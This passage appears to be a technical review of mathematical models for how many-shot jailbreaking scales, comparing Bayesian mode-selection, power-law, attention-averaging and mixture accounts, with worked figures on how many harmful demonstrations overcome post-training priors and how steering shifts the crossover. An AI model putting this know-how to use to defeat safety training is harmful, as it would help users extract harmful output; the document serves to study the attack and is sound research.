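Only the ratio of the two priors affects the result, so for harmful demonstrations π₊ can stand for π and π₋ for 1−π.

| Parameter | What it stands for | What it does to the curve |
|---|---|---|
| *P*₊ | Probability of the demonstrated answer under the mode that the demonstrations come from | Sets the ceiling |
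| *P*₋ | Probability of that answer under the rival modes | Sets the level while the rivals dominate |
| π₊, π₋ | Priors of the two sides | Move the rise earlier or later |
| κ | Efficiency: how much one demonstration counts | Stretches or compresses the axis of shots |

Dividing one side's weight by the other's recovers the two-mode formula, with ℓ = κ·ln(*P*₊/*P*₋).

κ has a large job to do on the personality questionnaire. Suppose the harmful mode says "yes" 95% of the time and the safe mode 0.1% of the time. If κ were 1, a single "yes" would be worth ln 950, or 6.9, and two demonstrations would almost cancel a prior of one in a million. To bring ℓ down to 0.2, κ has to be about 0.03, so that it takes some 34 demonstrations to supply the evidence of one ideal observation. Arora and colleagues justify the coefficient on the grounds that models process text token by token and that demonstrations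 differ in length and informativeness. That is reasonable, but it doesn't come from Bayes' rule. An ideal learner with correct probabilities for single-token answers would have κ equal to 1.

The same figures show that a model's behaviour without demonstrations may not reveal the prior. At zero shots the probability of "yes" is about 0.1%, nearly all of it from the safe mode's occasional "yes". If the prior on the harmful mode fell from one in a million to one in a billion, this probability would barely change, but at ℓ = 0.2 the crossover would come 35 shots later.

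One of the theorem's three assumptions is that the demonstrations are independent of one another given the mode, which would mean their order can't matter. In the small models of Xie and colleagues, however, reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40%.

The model also assumes that the prompt repeats one identical demonstration *n* times, which lets the formula use simple powers of *Pₘ*. With varied demonstrations, the formula would have to average a ratio over all possible prompts, and that average has no such simple form. Arora and colleagues point out that any law for average behaviour, including the power law, makes a similar simplification. This simplification is easier to accept for one-word answers than for paragraphs.

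Finally, the Bayesian model assumes finitely many distinct modes. One rival is therefore closest to the mode behind the demonstrations, and even its weight shrinks by a fixed factor with each shot. If modes vary continuously, there is always a closer rival that takes longer to eliminate. Xie and colleagues needed a separate argument for that case, and they proved only that the remaining error shrinks as the demonstrations get longer.

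### Why this is not a power law

In the two-mode model the NLL falls in two phases. While the harmful mode is still improbable, the probability of "yes" is close to π·*P*₊·*e*^(*n*ℓ), as long as the safe mode hardly ever says "yes". Taking minus the logarithm gives

NLL(*n*) ≈ −ln(π*P*₊) − *n*ℓ

This is a straight line in *n* that drops by ℓ with every shot. After the crossover, at *n*\* shots, the remaining probability of the safe mode shrinks exponentially and the NLL approaches a floor:

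NLL(*n*) ≈ −ln *P*₊ + (1 − *P*₋/*P*₊)·*e*^(−ℓ(*n*−*n*\*))

The floor, −ln *P*₊, corresponds to the offset *K* in the power law. If the harmful mode outputs "yes" 95% of the time, the NLL levels off at about 0.05.

(If the safe mode does say "yes" now and then, there is a flat stretch before the straight line. With the figures used for κ, the NLL would stay near 6.9 for roughly the first 35 shots, because until then most of the rare "yes" answers come from the safe mode.)

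Neither phase is a power law. A power law has the same steepness α everywhere on log-log axes. In the worked example, with no floor, the steepness at a given *n* is

*n*ℓ(1 − *p*(*n*)) / NLL(*n*)

which is 0.015 at one shot, 0.3 at 16, 7 at 64 and 26 at 128. Near the crossover an almost level line turns into a cliff. If there is a floor, the curve eventually flattens again, but it still has to pass over the cliff first. Anthropic's curves for the same kind of question become straight on log-log axes once there are enough shots, which is where this model predicts the sharpest bend.

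The exponential phase is a general feature of Bayesian updating on independent evidence. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026), a theoretical analysis, proves that the likelihood ratio between a wrong task and the right one decays exponentially. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) shows exponential decay in a simulation with one correct task and two rivals. An exact Bayesian calculation over 2,000 random prompts gave the rivals an average probability of 0.503 after one demonstration and about 10⁻⁸ after 64, which is a fall of about a quarter per demonstration on average. A power law through the same two points would need an exponent above 4.

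### What a smaller prior buys

The two models also predict different benefits to a developer from making the harmful answer rarer. The table gives both models the same one-shot probability of "yes", first about one in a million and then a thousand times smaller. The Bayesian model has ℓ = 0.2. The power law has α = 0.5 and *K* = 0, and its *C* rises from 13.6 to 20.5 between the two cases.

| Target probability of "yes" | Bayesian, π = 10⁻⁶ | Bayesian, π = 10⁻⁹ | Power law, *C* = 13.6 | Power law, *C* = 20.5 |
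|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58 shots | 93 | 35 | 79 |
| 50% | 69 | 104 | 386 | 877 |
| 90% | 80 | 115 | 16,700 | 37,900 |

In the Bayesian model, the smaller prior adds 35 shots to the number needed to reach any target. The higher *C* in the power law instead multiplies that number by 2.3, so it adds more shots when the number is already large.

The Bayesian model goes from 10% to 90% in 22 shots, whether the crossover is at 69 or at 6,900. Under this power law, reaching 90% takes 478 times as many shots as reaching 10%. A Bayesian model of this simple kind therefore looks safe for longer and then changes more abruptly.

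Additive shots are a problem for a developer who relies on the limited size of the context window. To keep the crossover beyond the 25,000 yes/no pairs that fit in a window of 1,000,000 tokens, training would have to reduce the prior to about 10⁻²¹⁷¹ with ℓ at 0.2, or cut ℓ to about 0.0006 with the prior at one in a million. It therefore matters a great deal whether fine-tuning changes the prior or ℓ.

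Bigelow and colleagues add a second way of moving the prior. Activation steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations in order to strengthen or weaken some trait. In their theory, steering with strength *m* adds *a*·*m* to the log-odds, where *a* is a constant, and does so regardless of the prompt. It therefore acts exactly like a change of prior. With evidence that grows in proportion to *n*, the crossover becomes

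*n* = −[log(π/(1−π)) + *a*·*m*] / ℓ

Steering against the trait then delays the crossover by a fixed number of shots for each unit of strength. (The version they fit to real models lets the evidence grow more slowly than *n*, and the delay is no longer constant.)

### Mixed and overlapping demonstrations

The model so far assumes that every demonstration is harmful and counts equally. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) relaxes both assumptions. Its model covers prompts with images as well as text, but the mathematics is the same for both.

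It begins with the same two modes and the same prior. Neither mode is pure: the harmful one produces a harmful answer with probability *p*ₕ and the safe one with a lower probability *p*ₛ. The chance of a harmful answer is then

P(harmful answer) = *p*ₛ + (*p*ₕ − *p*ₛ) × P(harmful mode | prompt)

For a given question, demonstrations can change only the last factor. The success rate therefore rises along an S-shaped curve from near *p*ₛ toward *p*ₕ, which it can't exceed.

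Harmless demonstrations enter as evidence for the safe mode. If a share *r* of the *n* demonstrations is harmful, and each harmless one takes ℓₛ off the log-odds, then

log-odds = log(π/(1−π)) + *n*·[*r*ℓ − (1−*r*)ℓₛ]

With ℓ and ℓₛ both 0.2 and a prior of one in a million, a prompt with 96 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations gives a 27% chance of the harmful mode, the same as a prompt with 64 harmful demonstrations alone. The bracket is zero when *r* equals ℓₛ/(ℓ + ℓₛ), which is one half here. A longer prompt with the same *r* makes the harmful mode more likely if *r* is above that value and less likely if it is below, however many harmful demonstrations the prompt contains.

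The Bayesian model assumes the sign of ℓₛ, but Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, found that the sign varies between LLMs. Harmless demonstrations lowered harmful compliance in two LLMs, made no significant difference in a third, and raised it slightly in a fourth.

The remaining term deals with repetition. Two questionnaire items about enjoying deceit tell a Bayesian learner less than an item about deceit and another about cruelty, because the answer to the first item already makes the answer to the second predictable. Zhang and colleagues subtract a penalty γ*ᵢⱼ* for every pair of harmful demonstrations, larger for similar pairs and never negative. With harmful demonstrations only, this gives

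log-odds = log(π/(1−π)) + *n*ℓ − (sum of γ*ᵢⱼ* over all pairs)

Even a small penalty per pair matters, because the number of pairs grows roughly as the square of *n*. If every pair in the worked example had a penalty of 0.001, the 2,016 pairs among 64 demonstrations would lower the log-odds of "yes" by about 2, reducing its probability from 27% to under 5%. The crossover would move from 69 demonstrations to about 88.

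The formula breaks down in long prompts if taken literally. With the same constant penalty, total evidence peaks at about 200 shots and then declines. Beyond about 312 shots the safe mode becomes more likely again, and by 401 shots total evidence is back to zero. A repeated example may add no evidence, but it shouldn't reduce the evidence from earlier ones. To avoid this, the penalty per pair would have to shrink as the prompt grows, and the theory doesn't specify how fast.

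## Why the curve may fall more slowly than simple Bayesian updating predicts

With a prior of one in a million and 0.2 nats of evidence per demonstration, the two-mode model predicts that the NLL of "yes" will fall more than 100,000-fold between 64 and 128 shots. A power law with an exponent of 1.7, about the steepest that the personality questionnaire curves seem to get, falls by a factor of only 3.2 over the same doubling. The curve may fall more slowly because something inside the network makes later demonstrations have less effect, or because the answers to individual questions change as abruptly as the model predicts but averaging over many questions hides it.

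### Averaging in an attention head

These models move information between positions in a text through components called attention heads. A head gives every earlier position a score, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the vectors (lists of numbers) at those positions. In the appendix to its April 2024 paper, Anthropic analysed a simplified model in which everything learned from the demonstrations must reach the final question through a single head's weighted average.

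Suppose the head gives each of the *n* demonstrations the same score, and gives a different score to the marker that opens every text. Let *c* be *e* raised to the power of the marker's score minus a demonstration's score. The marker then gets a weight of *c*/(*n* + *c*), and each demonstration gets 1/(*n* + *c*). The head's output is

*h*(*n*) = [*c*/(*n* + *c*)] × *v*₀ + [*n*/(*n* + *c*)] × (average of *v*₁ … *vₙ*)

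where *v*₀ is the vector from the marker, which contains nothing about the task, and *vᵢ* is the vector from demonstration *i*.

If the prompt repeats the same demonstration, every *vᵢ* is the same vector *v*, and the output differs from *v* only because the marker has some weight. With *c* = 1, the marker has half the total weight after one demonstration, 9% after ten and 1% after a hundred. For large *n*, the error is of order 1/*n*.

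Varied demonstrations add a second error. The yes/no items all have one thing in common (agreeing with the unpleasant statement), but each also differs from the rest (one is about lying, another about boredom). By the central limit theorem, the average of *n* independent deviations of this kind is of order 1/√*n*. At a hundred shots that is roughly a tenth of one deviation, while the marker's share is about a hundredth, so the variety among the demonstrations is the larger source of error.

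The remaining step connects the head's output to the loss. The rest of the network turns the output, together with the final question *x*, into a probability *f*(*x* + *h*). Close to the limit *v*, any smooth function is nearly a straight line (a first-order Taylor expansion), so

*f*(*x* + *h*(*n*)) ≈ *f*(*x* + *v*) + (slope of *f* at the limit) × (*h*(*n*) − *v*)

and the probability closes in on its limit *p*∞ at the same rate as the head's output. If *p*∞ is above zero, the logarithm is also nearly straight there, which gives

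NLL(*n*) ≈ −ln *p*∞ + *C*·*n*^(−α)

This is the fitted power law, with *K* equal to −ln *p*∞. The exponent α is 1 for exact repetition and 1/2 for varied demonstrations.

Anthropic changed the exponent for varied demonstrations in the version it presented at NeurIPS in December 2024. That version treats the demonstrations as random draws and averages over them. A deviation of order 1/√*n* is as likely to raise the probability as to lower it, so its first-order effect averages to zero. The second-order effect depends on the square of the deviation, so it shrinks as 1/*n*. By this corrected argument, the average probability of harmful compliance approaches its limit with exponent 1 for varied demonstrations too. So does the average NLL, since it is also a smooth function of the head's output. The 1/√*n* term remains only as variation between prompts.

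The toy model predicts an exponent of 1, but the measured exponents are about 0.1 or lower for long answers and probably above 1 for yes/no answers. The low values are easier to explain, because a large *K* makes a fitted line look shallow. The marker's weight, *c*/(*n* + *c*), can also hide the exponent. It equals 1/(1 + *n*/*c*), which is the bounded power law with *n*₀ = *c* and α = 1, and it stays almost flat until *n* gets near *c*.

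Slopes above 1 need a different explanation, because the Taylor step holds only when the head's output is already near its limit. On the yes/no questions, the probability of "yes" may rise from about one in 20,000 to 99.9%, and no straight-line approximation covers that range. If the log-odds of "yes" instead change in proportion to the head's output, from −10 when the marker has all the weight to +7 when the demonstrations have it all, and *c* is 10, the slope on log-log axes is about 2.5 between 32 and 64 shots and 1.5 between 64 and 128. A single averaging head can therefore produce steep stretches, but the curve bends throughout them, and the toy model no longer makes its one firm prediction.

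The model also doesn't explain why Anthropic found larger exponents in larger versions of Claude 2.0, because its derivation doesn't include the number of weights in the network. A larger network might have heads with a smaller *c*, so that the steep part of the curve begins earlier and a fit over the same range of shots is steeper. Anthropic doesn't propose this change to the theory.

Two of the assumptions are doubtful for long prompts. The first, a single bottleneck, comes from research by Hendel and colleagues and by Todd and colleagues on vectors that encode a task inside the network, but they studied prompts of around ten demonstrations, whereas Anthropic used hundreds. The second, that a head scores all demonstrations equally, is a simplification. If a head gave nearly all its weight to the latest 20 demonstrations, the average would stop improving after about 20.

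### Learning a rate instead of choosing a mode

The two-mode model allows only two hypotheses about who is answering. A Bayesian learner could instead estimate how often this assistant answers "yes", allowing any rate between 0 and 1. Pierre-Simon Laplace solved a problem of this kind about the sunrise in the 18th century. If every rate is equally likely beforehand and the sun has risen on all of *n* days, the probability that it rises the next day is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), a result known as the rule of succession.

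A Beta distribution extends the rule to learners who start with an opinion. A learner with a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior behaves as if it had already seen *a* answers of "yes" and *b* of "no". Post-training, on this view, adds a large stock of imaginary noes. After *n* demonstrations that all answer "yes",

*p*(*n*) = (*a* + *n*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*)

NLL(*n*) = ln(1 + *b*/(*a* + *n*))

When *n* is much larger than *b*, the NLL is close to *b*/*n*, which is a power law with *C* = *b*, α = 1 and *K* = 0. The table compares two priors, one with a 1% chance of "yes" at zero shots and one with a 0.1% chance.

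| Shots (*n*) | Probability, Beta(1, 99) | NLL | Probability, Beta(1, 999) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4.6 | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.3 | 1.1% | 4.5 |
| 100 | 50.5% | 0.68 | 9.2% | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 0.09 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.01 | 91% | 0.10 |

The harsher prior raises *C* from 99 to 999 and leaves the exponent at 1. Each NLL in the right-hand column is close to the one a row higher on the left, so the learner with the harsher prior needs ten times as many shots to reach a similar NLL. In the two-mode model with ℓ at 0.2, a tenfold smaller prior adds only 11.5 shots to the number needed, whatever that number was.

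The difference arises because a learner with a continuous range of hypotheses never fully rules out the wrong ones. An assistant that says "yes" 99% of the time will produce a hundred yeses in a row more than a third of the time, so a hundred yeses are only weak evidence against that rate. After *n* yeses, all rates above roughly 1 − 1/*n* are still plausible. The log-odds of another "yes" are ln((*a* + *n*)/*b*), which grows with the logarithm of *n*, whereas in the two-mode model they grow linearly with *n*.

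(The chance of a "yes" at zero shots doesn't fix the rest of the curve. Beta(0.1, 9.9), Beta(1, 99) and Beta(10, 990) all start at 1%, but they reach an even chance at about 10, 98 and 980 shots. A developer who tested the three learners without demonstrations would find them identical.)

An exponent of 1 is typical of Bayesian learning when the learner has continuous parameters to estimate. Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, calculated the total extra log-loss that a Bayesian learner incurs over *n* observations, compared with a forecaster who already knows the true distribution. For a source described by *k* unknown numbers, the expected total is about (*k*/2)·ln *n* plus a constant. The extra loss on the next observation is the rate at which this total grows, about *k*/(2*n*). More complicated behaviour has a larger *k*, which raises *C*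 but leaves α at 1. Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, obtained a comparable result for sources whose observations depend on one another and whose distribution changes over time, so the logarithmic growth doesn't require independent demonstrations.

In the table, *C* is 99, but Clarke and Barron's formula would give 1/2 for a single unknown rate. The formula doesn't apply here because it requires the true rate to lie strictly between 0 and 1. Demonstrations that always answer "yes" put the rate at 1, where a prior like Beta(1, 99) has almost no weight. If the demonstrations answered "yes" 90% of the time, the NLL would level off at an offset of 0.33, and the gap above that offset would eventually shrink as 1/(2*n*) whatever the values of *a* and *b*.

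Adding up the losses in this way also sets a limit on the two-mode model. A learner with prior π on the harmful mode gives any sequence of answers at least π times the probability that the harmful mode gives it. Taking logarithms, the learner's total NLL over the whole prompt can exceed that mode's own total by at most −ln π, which is 13.8 for a prior of one in a million. A power law with *C* = 8, α = 0.5 and *K* = 0 uses up this allowance by the third shot and goes on adding to the total without limit. In general, any power law with an exponent below 1 has a total that grows as *n*^(1−α), faster than the logarithm that Clarke and Barron derived. No ideal Bayesian learner with a fixed number of things to estimate can follow such a law indefinitely, unless its prior rules out the truth. (The coefficient κ in the formula of Arora and colleagues gets around the limit when it is below 1, because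 a learner with such a κ makes less of its evidence than Bayes' rule would.)

Over a limited range, an ideal learner's curve can look like a power law. With a Beta(1, 99) prior, the curve's slope on log-log axes steepens from 0.13 at one shot to 0.36 at ten and 0.72 at a hundred, and a straight line fitted to the first hundred shots would give an exponent well under 1.

However, the Beta model's slope never rises above 1, which is too shallow for the yes/no questions. The model puts the odds of "yes" after *n* shots at (*a* + *n*)/*b*, which is at most *n* times the odds after one shot. This limit holds even if each demonstration counts for more or less than one observation. A fall in NLL from 1 to 0.001 on a yes/no question means the odds rise about 1,700-fold, and the curves in Anthropic's plots do something like this within a few hundred shots, many of them from a higher starting NLL.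 The Beta model therefore predicts too slow a fall for the personality questionnaire, whereas a model that chooses between two modes predicts too abrupt a fall.

### Evidence with diminishing returns

For a learner between those two extremes, evidence would grow more slowly than *n* but faster than log *n*. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the total evidence from *n* demonstrations is ℓ·*n*^(1−*d*), where the discount exponent *d* lies between 0 and 1. When *d* is 0, every demonstration adds ℓ, as in the two-mode model. When *d* is 0.5, four demonstrations provide twice as much evidence as one, and a hundred provide ten times as much.

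The formula comes from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), an earlier study of training by some of the same researchers. It estimates how many observations an ideal Bayesian learner would need to match a neural network after a given number of training updates. It assumes that the network's loss falls as a power law, so that its excess loss at update *i* is *A*/*i*^*d*. Summing this over *N* updates gives about *A*·*N*^(1−*d*)/(1−*d*), and dividing by what an ideal learner gains from one observation gives an effective number of observations proportional to *N*^(1−*d*).

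Bigelow and colleagues applied the same calculation to demonstrations in a prompt instead of training updates. They modeled the NLL of the *i*-th demonstrated answer as a power law in *i*, summed it over the prompt, and divided the sum by the *n* units of evidence that an ideal learner would have collected. This gives a discount proportional to *n*^(−*d*). Multiplying the ideal learner's evidence by the discount gives ℓ·*n*^(1−*d*).

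Their full equation also includes activation steering, which again acts like a change of prior:

log-odds(*n*, *m*) = log(π/(1−π)) + *s*·*m* + ℓ·*n*^(1−*d*)

Here *m* is the strength of the steering and *s* a constant. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the crossover point:

*n*\* = [−(log(π/(1−π)) + *s*·*m*)/ℓ]^(1/(1−*d*))

#### The experiments

The main tests used the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B on five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions. Three sets cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. The other two cover moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning, which aren't necessarily harmful, though post-training suppresses them too. In each set, the answer that fits the trait or belief is "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half, so a model can't succeed just by repeating "yes". For each combination of 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 shots, and 33 steering strengths,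 the researchers averaged the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" over 100 random prompts.

They then fitted the prior log-odds, *s*, ℓ and *d* to the averages. To check the fit, they repeatedly set aside a tenth of the steering strengths, fitted the equation to the rest, and predicted the probabilities at the strengths they had left out. Across the five sets, the predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. The predicted crossover points correlated with the measured ones at 0.97.

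| Model or task | Correlation, probabilities | Correlation, crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 | not given |
| Traits the model already favours | 0.87 | not given |
| Sentiment labels with their meanings swapped | 0.96 | not given |

Llama 3.1 70B took on the traits after only a few demonstrations, fewer than the smaller models needed, which is consistent with Anthropic's finding that larger models learn faster in context. In the last row of the table, the model had to learn from its prompt that, for example, a positive sentence now had a different label. This took many more demonstrations than the personality traits did.

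These correlations are high, but they test the steering term more than the discount. The held-out steering strengths fell within the range used for fitting, and the prompt lengths were the same, so the equation was not tested on predicting 128 shots from the first 32. A correlation between probabilities also depends mostly on where each S-shaped curve rises. It barely reflects the difference between an NLL of 0.01 and one of 0.0001, where a power law and its alternatives differ most.

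Steering behaved like a change of prior only within a limited range of strengths. The log-odds changed in proportion to steering strength between about −3 and 3 for the three harmful traits, and between about −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two sets. Well outside these ranges, the model's behaviour broke down, and the probability of the trait's answer drifted to 50% even with long prompts. In at least one other model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

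#### What the discount does to the prior

If *d* is 0.5 and the crossover stays at 69 shots for a prior of one in a million, ℓ is about 1.66. A prior of one in a billion has log-odds 1.5 times as far below zero. Because evidence grows as the square root of *n*, the learner then needs 1.5² = 2.25 times as many shots, about 155, compared with 104 without the discount. The table gives the crossover for other values of *d*, with ℓ always chosen so that the first column is 69.

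| Discount exponent *d* | π = 10⁻⁶ | π = 10⁻⁹ | π = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 104 | 138 |
| 0.25 | 69 | 118 | 174 |
| 0.5 | 69 | 155 | 276 |
| 0.75 | 69 | 349 | 1,104 |

With a discount, lowering the prior therefore delays the crossover by more, and each further thousandfold cut adds a longer delay than the one before. A window of 1,000,000 tokens might hold 25,000 yes/no pairs, and to push the crossover past that point with *d* at 0.5, a developer would need a prior of about 10⁻¹¹⁴. That is still absurdly small, but far larger than the 10⁻²¹⁷¹ required when every demonstration adds 0.2 to the log-odds. The discount also makes the crossover more sensitive to steering towards the trait. Steering that halves the distance between the prior log-odds and zero cuts the crossover to a quarter, from 69 shots to 17.

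#### A power law goes in and a different curve comes out

Bigelow and colleagues say they added the discount because earlier studies had found power laws in context length. The discount therefore doesn't explain the power law, and nothing in the model accounts for the particular rate at which demonstrations lose value.

The equation doesn't return the power law that went into it, either. Once the harmful mode is well ahead, the NLL is close to

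[(1−π)/π] × *e*^(−ℓ·*n*^(1−*d*))

which is a stretched exponential. It falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential and, in the end, faster than any power law. With *d* at 0.5 and the crossover at 69, the slope on log-log axes is 0.07 at one shot, 0.5 at 16, 4 at 64 and 9 at 128. Without the discount the slopes at the same points are 0.015, 0.3, 7 and 26. The cliff after the crossover is gentler, but it is still a cliff.

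The derivation also requires *d*, the exponent of the power law that the NLL follows, to be below 1, because the sum over demonstrations grows as *n*^(1−*d*) only in that case. Anthropic's curves for the personality questionnaire appear to have exponents above 1. With such exponents the sum approaches a fixed total, so the derivation, taken literally, implies a limit to the evidence that demonstrations can provide. Bigelow and colleagues avoid this by fitting *d* to the data as a free parameter, which is reasonable, but the power law then no longer justifies the fitted discount.

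After the crossover, the NLL can follow a true power law only if the total evidence grows as a multiple of ln *n*. If the log-odds of "yes" are a constant plus *g*·ln *n*, the odds against "yes" shrink as *n*^(−*g*), and so does the NLL. The *n*-th demonstration then adds about *g*/*n* to the log-odds. The Beta model is the special case in which *g* is 1. A larger *g* would fit the steeper yes/no curves, and *g* could differ between small and large models, but neither Bayes' rule nor the attention model gives a reason for any particular value.

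### Averages over unlike questions

Anthropic and Bigelow et al. both report averages. Physicists and statisticians have long known that a suitably weighted sum of exponential decays can follow a power law, even though none of the individual curves does.

In a recent example, a model tries each problem *k* times and succeeds if any attempt is right. Earlier work had found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law in *k*. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this is odd, because if one attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *q*)^*k*, which decays exponentially. They tested the Pythia family of open models on 128 mathematics problems and found that every problem followed its own exponential, while the average over the problems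 followed a power law.

The average failure rate follows a power law because the success rate per attempt, *q*, varies widely from one problem to the next. The model solves easy problems within a few attempts, so the remaining failures increasingly come from problems it almost never solves. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent α if the share of problems with success rate near *q* behaves like *q*^(α−1) as *q* approaches zero. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in the average requires such a distribution. If success rates are spread evenly down to zero, α is 1. It is less than 1 if problems are concentrated near zero and greater than 1 if they are sparse there.

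The same mathematics can apply to demonstrations, with shots in place of attempts. Suppose every question on the personality questionnaire follows the two-mode model with the same prior, but the evidence per demonstration, ℓ, differs between questions. The NLL on each question then depends on *n* only through the product ℓ·*n*. If the density of questions near ℓ = 0 is proportional to ℓ^(α−1), the average NLL falls as *n*^(−α) for large *n*, even though the NLL on each question drops abruptly.

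One case can be worked exactly. Let each question's NLL decay as *e*^(−ℓ*n*), and let ℓ follow a Gamma distribution, a standard family of distributions for positive quantities, with shape α and rate *n*₀. The average over questions is then

(1 + *n*/*n*₀)^(−α)

which is the bounded power law that Anthropic fitted to its psychopathy data. With α = 0.5 and *n*₀ = 5, the mean value of ℓ is 0.1. A question with exactly that value would be down to 37% of its starting NLL at 10 shots and 0.005% at 100. The average over all questions is at 58% after 10 shots, 22% after 100 and 7% after 1,000. By then about 84% of what is left comes from the 8% of questions with ℓ below 0.001.

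This account has advantages over the others. The exponent can take any positive value, so it covers slopes both above and below 1. The exponent can also differ between models, since a larger model might have fewer questions on which each demonstration has almost no effect, which would make its exponent larger. The prior affects only the height of the line. Cutting it from one in a million to one in a billion delays the crossover on each question by a factor of 1.5, which for large *n* raises *C* by a factor of about 1.5^(1+α) and leaves α unchanged.

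Under this explanation, the power law lasts only while there are ever slower questions to take over the average. Schaeffer and colleagues show that if success rates have a lowest value above zero, the average eventually decays exponentially. They found that the average for the post-trained Llama 3 8B, which succeeded on every item within the number of attempts allowed, fell faster than any power law. Any real questionnaire has a finite number of items and therefore a slowest one, so a power law produced this way would eventually break down, though perhaps well beyond the prompt lengths tried so far.

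The analogy between attempts and shots is weakest at its starting point, the shape of the curve for a single problem or question. If attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail on a given problem must shrink exponentially with their number, whereas the sharp drop on each question as demonstrations are added is an assumption taken from the two-mode model.

The variation can produce a slow tail only if it comes from the final questions or from something else that stays fixed throughout a prompt. Differences between demonstrations average out, because a long prompt drawn at random contains plenty of both informative and uninformative ones, so the average evidence per shot ends up nearly the same in every prompt. Bigelow and colleagues do report variation between traits. Narcissism has a later crossover than the other four sets and responds less to steering, which they attribute to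 a weaker signal for that trait. Plotting a separate curve for each question could show whether questions within one trait differ enough to straighten the average curve.

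## Which curve fits the data, and whether models are Bayesian

The theories behind the curve each come with a formula, so one way to choose between them is to see which formula fits best. Arora and colleagues fitted four to the same measurements: the power law, the bounded power law, their own Bayesian law and a logistic curve. They added the logistic because the bounded power law levels off at both ends, as logistic curves do. With log *n* as its input, it reads

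NLL(*n*) = *C*₀/(1 + (*n*/*n*₀)^α) + *K*

The bounded power law differs from the logistic curve only in that the 1 is inside the power, and the two are identical when α is 1. The logistic curve is a good baseline because no theory of in-context learning leads to it. If a theory's formula doesn't fit the data better than this baseline, its fit is not evidence for the theory.

### Artificial text

Arora and colleagues first generated text from five hidden Markov models, as Xie and colleagues had done. A hidden Markov model is a random process that emits symbols according to a hidden state. Each document was equally likely to come from any of the five. The researchers then trained small language models of 1 to 16 layers on this text, using about the same amount of computation for each size.

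The test prompts consisted of short runs of symbols, each 3, 5, 8 or 10 long, all from one process. Each run served as a demonstration, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to the run's correct last symbol. Models with one or two layers did not learn in context, so the averages cover the five larger sizes.

The error measure is the root-mean-square gap between predicted and measured probabilities, divided by the average measured probability. An error of 0.03 means a typical miss of 3% of that average. To test extrapolation, they fitted each law to the start of a curve and measured its error on the rest. In the table, the columns for 10%, 20% and 50% show their results averaged over the five model sizes.

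| Law | Parameters for five processes | Fitted to whole curve | First 5% | First 10% | First 20% | First 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 15 | 0.0274 | 0.062 | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Bounded power | 20 | 0.0272 | 0.114 | 0.057 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| Logistic | 20 | 0.0268 | 0.081 | 0.061 | 0.035 | 0.029 |
| Bayesian | 16 | 0.0279 | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.029 |

The laws fit whole curves almost equally well. The Bayesian law extrapolates best from the first 5% of a curve, but the power law is slightly better from the first 10%. These models had a context window of 1,024 symbols, so 5% of a curve is at most about 5 to 13 demonstrations.

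The good result at 5% also depends on how the researchers simplified their law. The full version, with 31 parameters for five processes, fits whole curves about as well as the logistic but extrapolates worst, with an error of 0.182. Merging its parameters differently, which also leaves 16, gives an error of 0.060, hardly better than the power law's. The good result may therefore owe as much to a lucky choice of simplification as to Bayes' rule.

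Post-training made the curves harder to fit with any of the four laws. Their errors rose to about 0.07 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.085 after preference training, and stayed within 0.002 of one another.

### Seven released models

Arora and colleagues ran the same comparison on real models, using seven instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. The six datasets were three sets of personality questions (on psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism), the CREAK and LogiQA benchmarks, and a set of harmful requests. For each model and dataset, they built 50 prompts that filled a context window of 4,000 to 8,192 tokens. They discarded the last tenth of each window because many models' performance dropped there.

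The average errors were 0.160 for the logistic curve, 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but the logistic curve's advantage over the Bayesian law was.

The Bayesian law's small lead over the power law comes from just one of the 42 combinations of model and dataset. On harmful requests to Gemma 7B, the Bayesian law's error was 0.42 and the power law's was 0.63. Without that case, both laws have an average error of 0.156. Harmful requests account for almost two-thirds of the Bayesian law's total error, and on Gemma 2B every law's error was larger than the average probability.

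The fits were much better on the personality questions. Averaged over the seven models and three traits, the error was 0.054 for the Bayesian and power laws and 0.050 for the other two.

Arora and colleagues argued that Anthropic's simplified attention model must be missing the real mechanism, because it predicts a plain power law while laws that level off at small *n* fit real models better. This conclusion is too strong, because the plain power law is only the attention model's large-*n* limit. At small *n*, the attention model can level off just as the bounded power law does.

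They claimed only that their Bayesian theory was compatible with the data, because laws with no Bayesian basis fit equally well.

### A check on unseen prompts, and two clusters

Zhang and colleagues tested their version of the two-mode model by splitting their measured success rates into two sets, fitting a logistic formula to one and using it to predict the other. The root-mean-square error was 3.5 percentage points overall, and between 3.4 and 3.7 for text, images and mixtures of the two. So the formula also predicts success rates for combinations of conditions that it was not fitted to.

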